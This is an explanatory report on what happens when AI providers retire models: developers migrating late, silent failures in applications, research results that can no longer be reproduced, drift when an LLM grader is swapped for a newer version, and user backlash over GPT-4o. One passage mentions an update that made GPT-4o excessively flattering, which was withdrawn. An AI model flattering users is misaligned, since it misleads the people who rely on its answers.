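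The researcher searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each saved change to a project, called a commit, has a date and usually a short message about its purpose. The search found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026 that appeared to replace a retired model or service, in 17,703 projects, excluding copies of other projects (forks).

The researcher could match 5,139 of the commits, about 23%, to an announced retirement, and counted a developer's move as late if the commit was dated after the provider's official shutdown date.

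A search for model names also finds commits that mention a retired model without migrating an application away from it. For example, a developer may delete the model from a menu of available models although the application never depended on it. Two people therefore independently checked a sample of 300 commits and judged that 38% of the matched commits were not real migrations. If the rest are genuine, the results are based on about 3,200 migrations.

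The two checkers agreed closely. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was between 0.89 and 0.95:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.9 means that they actually agreed 95% of the time.

False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so a raw count would overstate how punctual developers were. The researcher corrected for this by weighting each type of commit by the share that the checkers had found genuine. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

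| | Before shutdown | After shutdown | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched commits | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Share judged genuine | 30% | 85% | |
| Estimated real migrations | 12 | 51 | 81% |

The totals of 22,555 and 5,139 are raw counts, while the 82% is a reweighted estimate (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%). Raw and reweighted results differed by only a few percentage points for the files developers changed and the models they moved to.

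### Errors that looked like answers

A shutdown should be easy to notice, because requests to the old model fail. Anthropic's API, for example, returns error 404 ("not found"). Several developers in the study learned of a retirement this way. Providers also email a warning to the account that created the access key, but that account may belong to a contractor who has since left.

Some failures were silent, however. Programmers often write code that catches an error and does something harmless instead of crashing. A customer service tool might respond to any error with "Sorry, I couldn't find an answer to that." Once the model is retired, every customer gets this reply, which looks like something the model wrote. The tool keeps running and its owner sees no error message. In some of the projects, such code hid the failure for weeks.

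If the bookkeeper's application caught the error and filled in a zero, the mistake could reach the accounts.

### Six added lines or 693

The work needed to switch models depended on how the application used the old one. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 added lines of code. Applications with a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693, because replacing such a model takes more than changing a name.

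Lines of code are a rough measure of effort. Six lines may take five minutes to write but days to test, and a commit can include changes unrelated to the retirement. The count also leaves out work done elsewhere, such as preparing new training examples.

Of the migrating applications, 94% had the model's name written directly into their code. Only 6.5% of migrations involved only a change to a settings file. Just 4% mentioned a set of tests for the new model, though some developers may have tested it without saying so. Testing matters because each upgrade can make some answers reliably worse, as Xu and Wu found for OpenAI's models.

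Although a retirement forces developers to reconsider their choice of model, only 8% of migrations switched to another provider. Developers who stayed may have been satisfied with their provider, or they may have wanted the quickest repair, since switching usually requires a new account, a new request format and another round of prompt changes. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that customers don't mind retirements.

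### How much longer notice seems to help

Migrations were much more likely to come after shutdown when notice was short. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations came after shutdown. Only 13% did when OpenAI gave a year's notice for the Assistants API, a service for building applications that could use tools and keep track of a conversation.

The researcher estimated the relation with logistic regression, which works with odds rather than percentages. The odds of a late migration are the number of late migrations divided by the number of early ones. If 90 out of 100 are late, the odds are 90 ÷ 10, or 9. The estimated coefficient was −1.36 on the natural logarithm of the notice period, which gives:

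new odds = old odds × (new notice ÷ old notice)^−1.36

Doubling the notice period therefore cuts the odds of a late migration by about 61%. The next table assumes that 90% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, which is odds of 9 to 1. The late percentage falls more slowly at first, because the odds must drop below 1 to 1 before early migrations outnumber late ones.

| Notice | Calculation | Odds of being late | Late share |
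|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Starting point | 9.0 | 90% |
| 180 days | 9 × 3^−1.36 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 365 days | 9 × 6.08^−1.36 | 0.8 | 44% |

On this estimate, two-thirds of migrations would still be late with six months' notice, and 44% would be late with a year's notice. The Assistants API did far better, with only 13% late. The formula gives a rate that low only for notice periods of more than three years.

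Part of the gap may come from timing. The Assistants API shut down on 26 August 2026, and the study came out in September, at most 35 days later. Since the median migration in the study came 39 days after shutdown, many late moves from the Assistants API had probably not happened yet. The researcher tried to limit this problem but acknowledges it remains. If only half of the late migrations had appeared by then, the true late share would be about 23%. For the share to reach 44%, the number of late migrations would have to grow about fivefold.

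Developers also had more warning than the official year. When OpenAI (2025) announced the shutdown, it referred to an earlier statement that it would retire the Assistants API once the replacement, the Responses API, could do the same things. When the year began, the replacement was ready and OpenAI had written instructions for moving to it. Users of a retired model don't always have a suitable successor when the retirement is announced.

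Developers who migrate early may also have to migrate a second time. In its *Assistants migration guide*, OpenAI told developers to start by turning each assistant into a prompt object, a set of instructions stored on OpenAI's servers. In June 2026, it announced that it would shut down prompt objects too, on 30 November. Developers who had followed the guide promptly then had to move the same instructions into their application's own code.

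### Other explanations for the difference

The study includes thousands of migrations but far fewer retirements. Everyone affected by a retirement gets the same notice, so another thousand commits about the same model add little evidence on whether notice length matters. The 89% and 13% figures also come from different companies and different kinds of product. People who built on the Assistants API may have maintained their projects more carefully than people who used a cheap Claude model for a weekend experiment, regardless of the notice period.

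Comparing retirements by the same provider is fairer. Anthropic shut down both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on 19 February 2026, after 114 days' notice for Sonnet and 62 for Haiku. If 90% of the Haiku migrations were late, the formula implies that about 80% of the Sonnet migrations were late. A gap of that size would support the estimate, although the two models may have attracted different users.

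The retirements OpenAI announced in April 2026 offer another test. According to *Deprecation notice*, some of the models were to shut down on 23 July and others, including GPT-4 Turbo, on 23 October. OpenAI gave about twice as much notice for the October group, but those models shut down too late for the study to include them.

The search probably favoured late migrations because it could find only commits whose messages named the retired model. Someone who has just traced an outage to a missing model is likely to name it, while someone who upgrades in good time may write only "use newer model". In a sample of 100 real migrations, 82 of them late, the search would have to have missed 64 early ones for the true late share to be 50%. That is a lot, but nobody knows how many it missed, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

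The study leaves out applications that stopped working and were never repaired, because they produced no commit. This omission biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Fewer than 1% of the matched projects carried GitHub's "archived" label, but many people abandon a project without adding it.

GitHub also limits each search to 1,000 results, and the researcher kept only the first 200 to 300 from each period searched, so the study undercounts busy months. When the researcher repeated 12 of the searches a day later, the nine that had stayed below the limit returned the same commits.

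The search of public code on GitHub misses companies' private code and finds few of the automations that people build without programming. Make, a service for connecting applications through a visual editor, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customers had to pick a new model themselves. They may be slower than programmers to work out what went wrong, or they may be faster because Make told them which setting to change.

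### A late commit is not always an outage

The checkers classed only 40% of the late migrations as repairs to software in use, although the study's summary describes the late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. If that share holds across the whole study, about a third of all migrations (40% of the 82% that were late) were clear cases of a developer repairing software in use after its model had been retired. The other late migrations may include examples, unused code and projects that had already stopped using the model.

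Some applications kept working after the developer's shutdown date because they reached the model through another company. Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists 23 August as the shutdown date for existing customers. A Google Cloud customer who replaced the model in July would seem three months late by Anthropic's date, even though the model had about a month left on Google Cloud.

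Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026 and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Applications that still used the old name got answers from the new model, so their developers could update the name weeks later without an outage, though the answers might have changed in the meantime.

Because of these cases, 82% overstates how often a retirement broke an application. It is a more convincing estimate of how often developers updated their code after the official date.

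### Google's postponed deadline

Google postponed one model's shutdown by 62 days while developers were preparing to stop using it. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a developer had been told that Gemini 2.0 models would shut down on 31 March 2026 but then saw 1 June in Google's documentation. Google's release notes had given the June date on 18 February.

This offers a partial check on the effect of notice, because the provider and the model stayed the same while the available time changed. If developers act on announced deadlines, many should have moved by the end of March, even though the model still worked. If they mostly wait for something to break, the moves should cluster after 1 June. The study's data are poorly suited to distinguishing these patterns, because false matches were especially common for Google's retirements and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the retirement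 most likely to exceed GitHub's search limit.

The change of date also affects who counts as late. A developer who moved on 15 April was two weeks late by the first date and almost seven weeks early by the second. Some developers who look early may have been working to the March deadline, so their timing is weak evidence of how much the extra time helped.

Developers can have good reasons to delay switching models. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, one group asked Google either to keep the 2.0 models longer or give a timetable for a cheap successor. They used the models to read scanned documents, extract data and write summaries, and didn't want to pay for reasoning. Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3 March and the finished version on 7 May. The original deadline would have given anyone who wanted that model four weeks to test a preview. The postponement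 let them test the finished version before the old model shut down.

Switching models before the old one shuts down can also cause problems for users. Google had listed 17 June 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Retell AI, which runs voice agents for other businesses, moved its customers to a Gemini 3 model on 2 May to avoid an interruption. One customer, aamran, complained in *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?* that an agent with prompts written for the old model no longer worked properly.

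Google then changed its plans. By June, its *Gemini deprecations* page gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date, and in September it said it would keep serving the 2.5 models to existing users until further notice. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Aamran's agent had lost the model seven months earlier. By the study's measure, Retell AI's move was a success because it came before shutdown.

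### What providers and developers could change

The study recommends that providers give longer notice. It argues that they would lose few customers by doing so, since only 8% of migrations lead to another company, and that applications would avoid weeks of downtime. The results are consistent with a benefit from longer notice, but they don't establish how large it is. The argument that longer notice would burden providers little is weaker, because it considers only lost customers. The main objection to keeping old models is the computing capacity they use, which the study didn't measure.

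It also recommends putting warnings in the model's replies and in the logs of the software libraries developers use to send requests. Unlike an email, these warnings reach the running application. Anthropic's Python library already does something like this. A test published by Supermodel Tools checks that the library issues a warning whenever a program calls a model on its list of deprecated models.

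Such a warning can prompt a switch to another model. In *Which models should we switch to since current model gives message*, a user of a DeepLearning.AI course saw a notice that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would shut down on 19 February 2026 and asked what to use instead. The staff replied that they were switching the course materials to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

But 89% of the migrations from Anthropic's models were still late. A program with an old copy of the library may have an out-of-date list, and many people never read their logs. Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli found that Java programmers largely ignored warnings about outdated functions, though those functions usually kept working for some time. A retired model stops on a fixed date, so people may take the warning more seriously.

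The researcher suggests that developers use an automatic check that compares the model names in their code with providers' retirement lists and blocks new releases as a shutdown approaches. Such a check could find most of the applications, since 94% had the model name in their code. The researcher expects that it would have prevented most late migrations, but didn't test it. These checks usually run when somebody changes the code, so they would do little for a project that nobody has touched for a year.

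Keeping the model's name in a settings file would make many repairs shorter but might not make them earlier. Projects that used an abstraction layer, software that lets an application send requests to several providers in one format, had less code to change but were no more likely to switch models in time. Nor were popular projects or those that had been through an earlier retirement. A business that wants to know whether a supplier is ready for the next shutdown should ask who checks the retirement dates, as well as whether the supplier can use several models.

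The most directly supported advice is for applications to display an error when their model is unavailable. This doesn't prevent an outage, but the owner can begin the repair that day. The silent failures in the study are enough to show the problem, so this advice doesn't depend on the estimated effect of notice.

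## Researchers whose results depend on a withdrawn model

A developer whose model shuts down can usually get the application working again with another model. A researcher who has published results from the old model has a harder problem, because the results describe that model, and its successor may behave differently. Retirement also disrupts studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, for example to grade essays or search results.

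### Three days' notice for Codex

Codex was a family of OpenAI models for writing code, which the company had offered since 2021 as a free, limited beta. According to OpenAI's list, the company announced on Monday 20 March 2023 that it would shut down all four models that Thursday. In an email to customers, which a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo and said the change would let it invest more in its newest models. One developer in the thread used prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, but GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only about 4,000.

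In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. They thought this was probably an undercount, because it missed unfinished papers and those published elsewhere. But a paper can mention Codex without relying on it for its results.

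Their main argument was that if a second team repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the two models differ. The team would need the original model to find out, and OpenAI had never released Codex for others to run. Pinning a study to a snapshot offered little protection, since OpenAI at the time kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

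OpenAI's spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex had been free and in a limited beta from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). That is a reasonable answer to a company that built a product on a beta, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to check a published paper. After the criticism, Altman announced that OpenAI would keep supporting Codex for researchers, who had to apply through a form. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that OpenAI didn't say who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take. OpenAI promised access only "for a limited period of time".

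The reprieve seems to have lasted a little over nine months. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) reports a 15-minute fault in the main Codex model on 2 June, so the model was still running then. OpenAI's list gives it a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Customers who had already set it up on Microsoft's cloud could keep it until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

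### Access to retired models today

OpenAI still runs a programme for researchers, but it doesn't restore access to retired models. The *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in API credits for "publicly available models". OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits. A researcher who needs a retired model would have to ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity.

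Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who need them for ongoing and comparative studies. It keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again "at some point". Researchers can already request API access to Claude Opus 3, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models.

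Many more papers now depend on these policies than in 2023. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched biomedical abstracts for the names of specific models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of these, the model had been retired by the time the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models that had already been retired, so most of the papers appeared while other teams could still rerun the work. But a third of the papers that named Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement.

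The 42% figure is out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues collected the retirement dates in July 2026, when GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none. Both are now due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so any paper that used them and came out after 14 January 2025 also falls within the two years. Counting every mention of the two models would raise the share to 58%, though the true figure is lower because some of the papers came out too early to count. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a GPT-4o snapshot to extract the model names, so their method depends on a model with the same shutdown date.

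*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested eight models and reports that a provider withdrew four of them only a month after the measurements.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) found that most obstacles to repeating software engineering studies were familiar ones, such as missing files, poor documentation and faulty code. Deprecated models were the only obstacle specific to language models. Many such studies would therefore remain hard to repeat even if providers never retired a model.

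### New versions of a grader for search results

To test a search engine, researchers check how well the passages it returns answer people's queries. Human graders are expensive, so many researchers now use a language model instead. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines what happens when researchers replace the grading model with a newer one but keep the same prompt.

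They used two public test sets, from 2019 and 2020, in which people had graded how relevant each passage was to a query on a scale from 0 to 3. The sets come from the Deep Learning Track of TREC, a series of shared tests for search technology. Yu and colleagues had 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models grade the same passages with two prompts:

- UMBRELA asks the model to consider the query and passage step by step, then give a grade from 0 to 3.
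- EXAM breaks the job up. A model first writes questions that a good passage should answer. The grader then rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each one, and these ratings determine the final grade. The oldest version in each family wrote the questions for all the later ones, so that only the grading changed.

Yu and colleagues counted negative flips, which they call regressions, and treated a grade as correct only if it exactly matched the human grade. The table shows some of the upgrades. Agreement is the share of passages the model graded correctly.

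| Upgrade | Prompt | Agreement, 2019 set | Agreement, 2020 set | Regressions, share of all passages | Share of old correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% | 10–12% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.2% → 53.3% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 44.8% → 52.2% | 52.9% → 54.1% | 11.5% | 22–26% |
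| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% | 4–5% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | UMBRELA | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% | 46–50% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | EXAM | 39.0% → 45.1% | 50.4% → 51.4% | 11.5% | 23–30% |

The paper describes the regression rates as shares of the old version's correct grades, but the numbers are consistent only as shares of all passages. The rate is 6.7% for the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 21.8% for switching back. If both are shares of all passages, the difference of 15.1 points should equal the rise in agreement, and it does fall between the rises on the two sets, 13.0 and 16.9 points. The last column of the table converts the rates into shares of the old correct grades, which makes them about twice as large or more. Most entries in that column are ranges because agreement differed between the two sets.

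With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, agreement improved on both sets, but out of every 1,000 passages, the new version misgraded 57 that its predecessor had graded correctly. To produce the overall gain, it must have corrected roughly 90 to 130 that its predecessor had misgraded.

In the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8% with the UMBRELA prompt and 11.5% with the EXAM prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that EXAM's many steps give a small change in the model more chances to alter the final grade. But when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, EXAM had fewer than half as many regressions as UMBRELA, possibly because its fixed questions kept the new model closer to the task. A team therefore needs to test both prompts on the upgrade in question to know which is more stable.

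Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash examine regressions within the Gemini Flash family by comparing the two versions' reasoning. With UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31%). With EXAM, it was grading slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant (33%). In another 18% of the EXAM cases, the reasoning was sound but the final grade contradicted it. These explanations are tentative, since Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models tested and people checked only 50 of its classifications.

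Some of the regressions may be due to chance, because the main comparison used one grade per passage from each version. Yu and colleagues repeated the 2019 test three times for the Gemini Flash models and found that average agreement hardly changed, but individual grades can change even when the average doesn't. The 2.3% regression rate between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash is a rough upper limit on regressions due to chance, since it includes any random changes. Chance therefore probably can't explain most of the 4.8% between versions 2.5 and 3.5, unless the older version was much less consistent.

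### When the measuring scale moves

If a model that writes code gets worse, its users can compare its new programs with the old ones. That comparison is harder with a model used as a grader, because changing the grader also changes the scores they would compare. Suppose a firm tests its search engine in March and October by recording the share of passages that the grader calls relevant, but replaces the grader between the tests. A change in that share could come from the search engine, the grader, or both.

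| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| March search results | 60% | 69% |
| October search results | 57% | 66% |

The firm sees 60% in March and 66% in October and concludes that its search engine has improved by six points. Either grader, used in both months, would have shown a decline of three points, but the new grader scores nine points higher than the old one, which hides the decline. To detect it, the firm needs the passages from March, not just the score, so that it can have the new grader score them again and compare 69% with 66%.

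The same thing happens if the new grader is more accurate. It can also be unfair to other people. A research group that published a score from the old grader may appear to have been overtaken by a rival with a worse search engine, just because the rival used the new grader.

Subtracting nine points would correct the firm's average, but some changes in a grader can't be corrected this way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. But Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals identical scores, although it wrote a different assessment of each one. Of the proposals that the previous version had placed in the top 30%, 59% were no longer there. No adjustment to the new scores can recover the old ranking,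 because it can't separate proposals with the same score.

The direction of a change is also hard to guess. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five model updates it examined changed how severely the models graded essays, making some more lenient and others stricter.

### What researchers can preserve

The easiest precaution is to save every response, along with the prompt, the settings and the exact model name. Others can then check the calculations, reclassify the answers or have a new grader score them. Once the model is withdrawn, though, they can't ask it a new question or see whether it would give the same answer twice. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* cites an earlier study by Johnson and Obradovich that used OpenAI's text-davinci-003. After OpenAI withdrew the model, readers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody could generate the answers again.

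Open-weight models solve more of the problem, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run new experiments on it. Zhang and Yang could study Mistral's failure in detail because they had fixed copies of both versions. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that must stay reproducible for a long time, such as support for clinical guidelines, and suggest archiving the weights with the paper. Only 12% of the mentions they counted were of open-weight models.

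Researchers can't substitute an open model when the commercial model is what they are studying. A study of the medical advice people get from ChatGPT, for example, has to test ChatGPT. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models are generally unsuited to science, but it allows for exceptions and asks researchers to justify their choice of model.

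Researchers who must change graders can run both versions on the same subset of cases before the old one shuts down, to measure how their scores differ. A small subset gives only a rough estimate. In the search example, suppose the two graders disagree on 16% of passages. A random sample of 200 passages would put the nine-point shift between about 4 and 14 points, which is too imprecise to detect a three-point decline. With 2,000 passages, the margin would be less than two points either way.

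The subset also has to resemble the rest of the work. Gemma 4 was 0.3 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on examples that Zhang and Yang had chosen for the purpose, but only 0.1 stricter on a broader set, where the difference could have been due to chance. They recommend checking about 200 gradings to find out what kind of change has occurred. If the scores have only shifted, researchers can adjust them. If the ranking has changed, they need to grade everything again. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, they shouldn't use it. Researchers need time with both versions to do this, and Codex users had only three days.

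Access by request is the only one of these remedies that allows new experiments on a closed model that has already been shut down. A critic could test whether a published result holds for different prompts or patients, which can't be done with archived responses. But the provider decides who gets access and for how long, which is awkward if the study might embarrass the provider. Continued access also uses computing capacity, which providers could reduce by reopening retired models for only a few weeks each year, on dates announced in advance so that researchers could plan their replications.

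## The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 without notifying users in advance, whereas it had given researchers three days' notice before withdrawing Codex. Some users complained that their work suffered, and others that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o, but only for paying users.

### From launch to partial return

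By August 2025, GPT-4o was more than a year old and had been the default model for most ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini for all signed-in users. GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower one that reasoned before answering, and a router chose between them.

OpenAI wanted to spare people from having to choose from a long menu of models. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, agreed that the menu was badly designed. Many people had stayed on GPT-4o and missed a year of improvements, so the change could help them.

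Each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5. According to OpenAI's release notes, which Willison quotes, existing conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. The older models remained available through the API, so developers' applications kept working as before.

| August 2025 | What OpenAI did | Who could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Began replacing the older models with GPT-5 | Only accounts still waiting for GPT-5 |
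| 8 August | Promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers | No change yet |
| 9–10 August | Restored it behind a "show legacy models" setting | Plus subscribers as well |
| 12 August | Put it back in the menu by default | All paying users |

Sam Altman made the 8 August promise in a reply on Reddit. He said OpenAI would watch GPT-4o usage to decide how long to keep the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to Sunday 10 August, but Willison had already recorded it on Friday 8 August. GPT-4o returned over the weekend, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*.

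On 12 August, Altman added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired GPT-4o again. OpenAI restored GPT-4.5 only for subscribers to Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because the model needed so much computing capacity.

OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o for free users, so those who had relied on it had to subscribe or do without it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists the plans that included it. The cheapest for an individual was Plus, at $20 a month.

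### Four kinds of complaint

Some of the anger was about faults at the launch. The router broke down for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* also lists tight usage limits and misleading performance graphs. OpenAI repaired the router, doubled the limits for Plus subscribers and promised to show which model was answering. People who compared the two models on the first day may therefore have judged GPT-5 too harshly.

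GPT-5 disrupted some people's work even when it functioned properly. Willison quotes a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role-play and long conversations, and who found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with that work. Willison also thought automatic routing made replies less predictable for experienced users.

Others disliked the new model's tone. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it designed GPT-5 to be less effusive and use fewer emojis. At launch, the company offered four preset personalities for people who wanted a different style. After the complaints, Altman said the next version would feel warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

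For some users, GPT-4o's tone was part of a relationship with the model. Platformer quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A new personality setting might make replies less curt, but it would not necessarily restore what this person felt they had lost.

Finally, people who had paid for a choice of models objected to losing it, whichever model was better. *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, claims that customer support promised in June that OpenAI would not remove any models when GPT-5 arrived. Nobody has confirmed this, but it explains why the writer saw the removal as a broken promise.

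### What the #Keep4o posts contain

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined how protesters explained their objections. Lai collected 1,482 public English posts from 381 accounts on X (formerly Twitter), all using the hashtag #keep4o and posted between 6 and 14 August 2025.

Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it expressed. They agreed on about 95% of the markings, though chance alone produces high agreement when most themes are rare. Kappa, which corrects for this, averaged only about 0.51. A measure that Lai considers better suited to rare themes was 0.93. The counts below include a post under a theme only if both researchers marked the post with that theme.

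| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental dependency | 192 | 13% |
| Attachment to the model | 402 | 27% |
| Both | 93 | 6% |
| None of the ten themes | 871 | 59% |

Lai describes instrumental dependency as reliance on the model in professional work. One creative professional, for instance, called losing GPT-4o without notice a "huge blow to business". But only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for productivity, and one for relying on the model to make decisions. The other 136 or more posts counted as instrumental dependency must have been included because of a code called "personal relevance", which covers people who felt respected or understood by the model. The 13% is therefore a poor estimate of how many protesters depended on GPT-4o for work.

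Attachment was more common and more clearly defined. People gave the model names, described it as a companion and wrote about its removal as a death. One user wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui", meaning the companion could not survive a change of model. Lai argues that this belief left people with little to do except protest. If the companion existed only in GPT-4o, they could not recreate it with another company's chatbot.

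### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai also examined whether people who complained about losing a choice protested differently from the rest. A computer program searched the posts for three lists of phrases. One list indicated lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced". Another indicated claims about rights, such as "consent" or "user control", and the third indicated grief or betrayal. For each comparison, Lai calculated a risk ratio:

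risk ratio = share among posts that mention lost choice ÷ share among the other posts

A ratio of 1 means no difference. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Language in the post | Definition of lost choice | Posts that mention lost choice | Other posts | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Any mention | 27.7% | 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28–2.68) |
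| Rights | Explicit mentions only | 30.6% | 14.9% | 2.05 (1.42–2.97) |
| Grief or betrayal | Any mention | 19.3% | 13.4% | 1.44 (0.91–2.28) |
| Grief or betrayal | Explicit mentions only | 15.3% | 13.6% | 1.12 (0.64–1.96) |

Posts about lost choice used the language of rights almost twice as often as other posts, but did not reliably differ in their use of the language of grief. Lai attributes the difference in rights language to reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom. On this account, people who missed GPT-4o grieved, and those who felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them also demanded a say in it.

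The evidence linking lost choice to rights language is thin because it depends on very few posts. Rights language appeared in 51.6% of the posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but that is only 16 of 31 posts. Lai calls the result suggestive. The published percentages imply that 83 posts mentioned lost choice in any form. Of the 52 without the most coercive wording, 7 used rights language. That is about 13%, slightly below the rate in posts that did not mention lost choice, so the whole association comes from the 31 coercive posts.

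The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. They are calculated as if each post were independent, but ten accounts wrote 28% of the total, and one account wrote 79 posts. Vocabulary may also account for part of the link. Lai kept the lists separate, but "removed without consent" is an example of lost choice and "consent" is an example of rights language. People who write "forced" may also be more likely to argue about rights, regardless of what OpenAI did.

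The two researchers read the posts themselves and found some reference to lost choice in roughly 670 of them, or 45%. The program's phrase list had caught only about 70 of these. Their reading is better evidence than the risk ratio that lost choice mattered to the protesters. It doesn't show that lost choice started the protest, although Lai's abstract calls it a "key catalyst". Testing that would require a comparison group that also got GPT-5 as the default but could still choose GPT-4o.

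### What a hashtag can't measure

Lai's sample helps explain why people protested. Some complained about work, some about a relationship and some about both, and the quotations include reasons that a satisfaction score would not capture.

The sample can't show how many ChatGPT users were harmed. Everyone in it had used a hashtag that asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, and people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to use it. The sample also leaves out people who lost something but stayed silent, posted elsewhere or wrote in another language. Some of the people who did post may have exaggerated their distress to persuade OpenAI.

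ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the 381 accounts amount to about one for every 1.8 million. Neither this ratio nor the 27% is an estimate of harm. A useful estimate would need a random sample of people who had used GPT-4o, ideally with questions about their work and wellbeing before and after the change.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Naito classified 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as showing attachment, for example because they described the model as a trusted partner or expressed pain at no longer being able to talk to it. English posts more often contained insults, jokes or criticism of how OpenAI ran its service.

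Naito attributes the gap to a stronger emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but didn't test this explanation. The gap may also reflect differences between the kinds of people who use X in Japan and in English-speaking countries. The coding may have widened it too. Naito and a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, classified the posts separately, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. Posts with an ambiguous emotional tone went into the more emotional category, and these were more common in Japanese. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a company that follows only the English complaints could misjudge how users elsewhere feel.

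### Replika in February 2023

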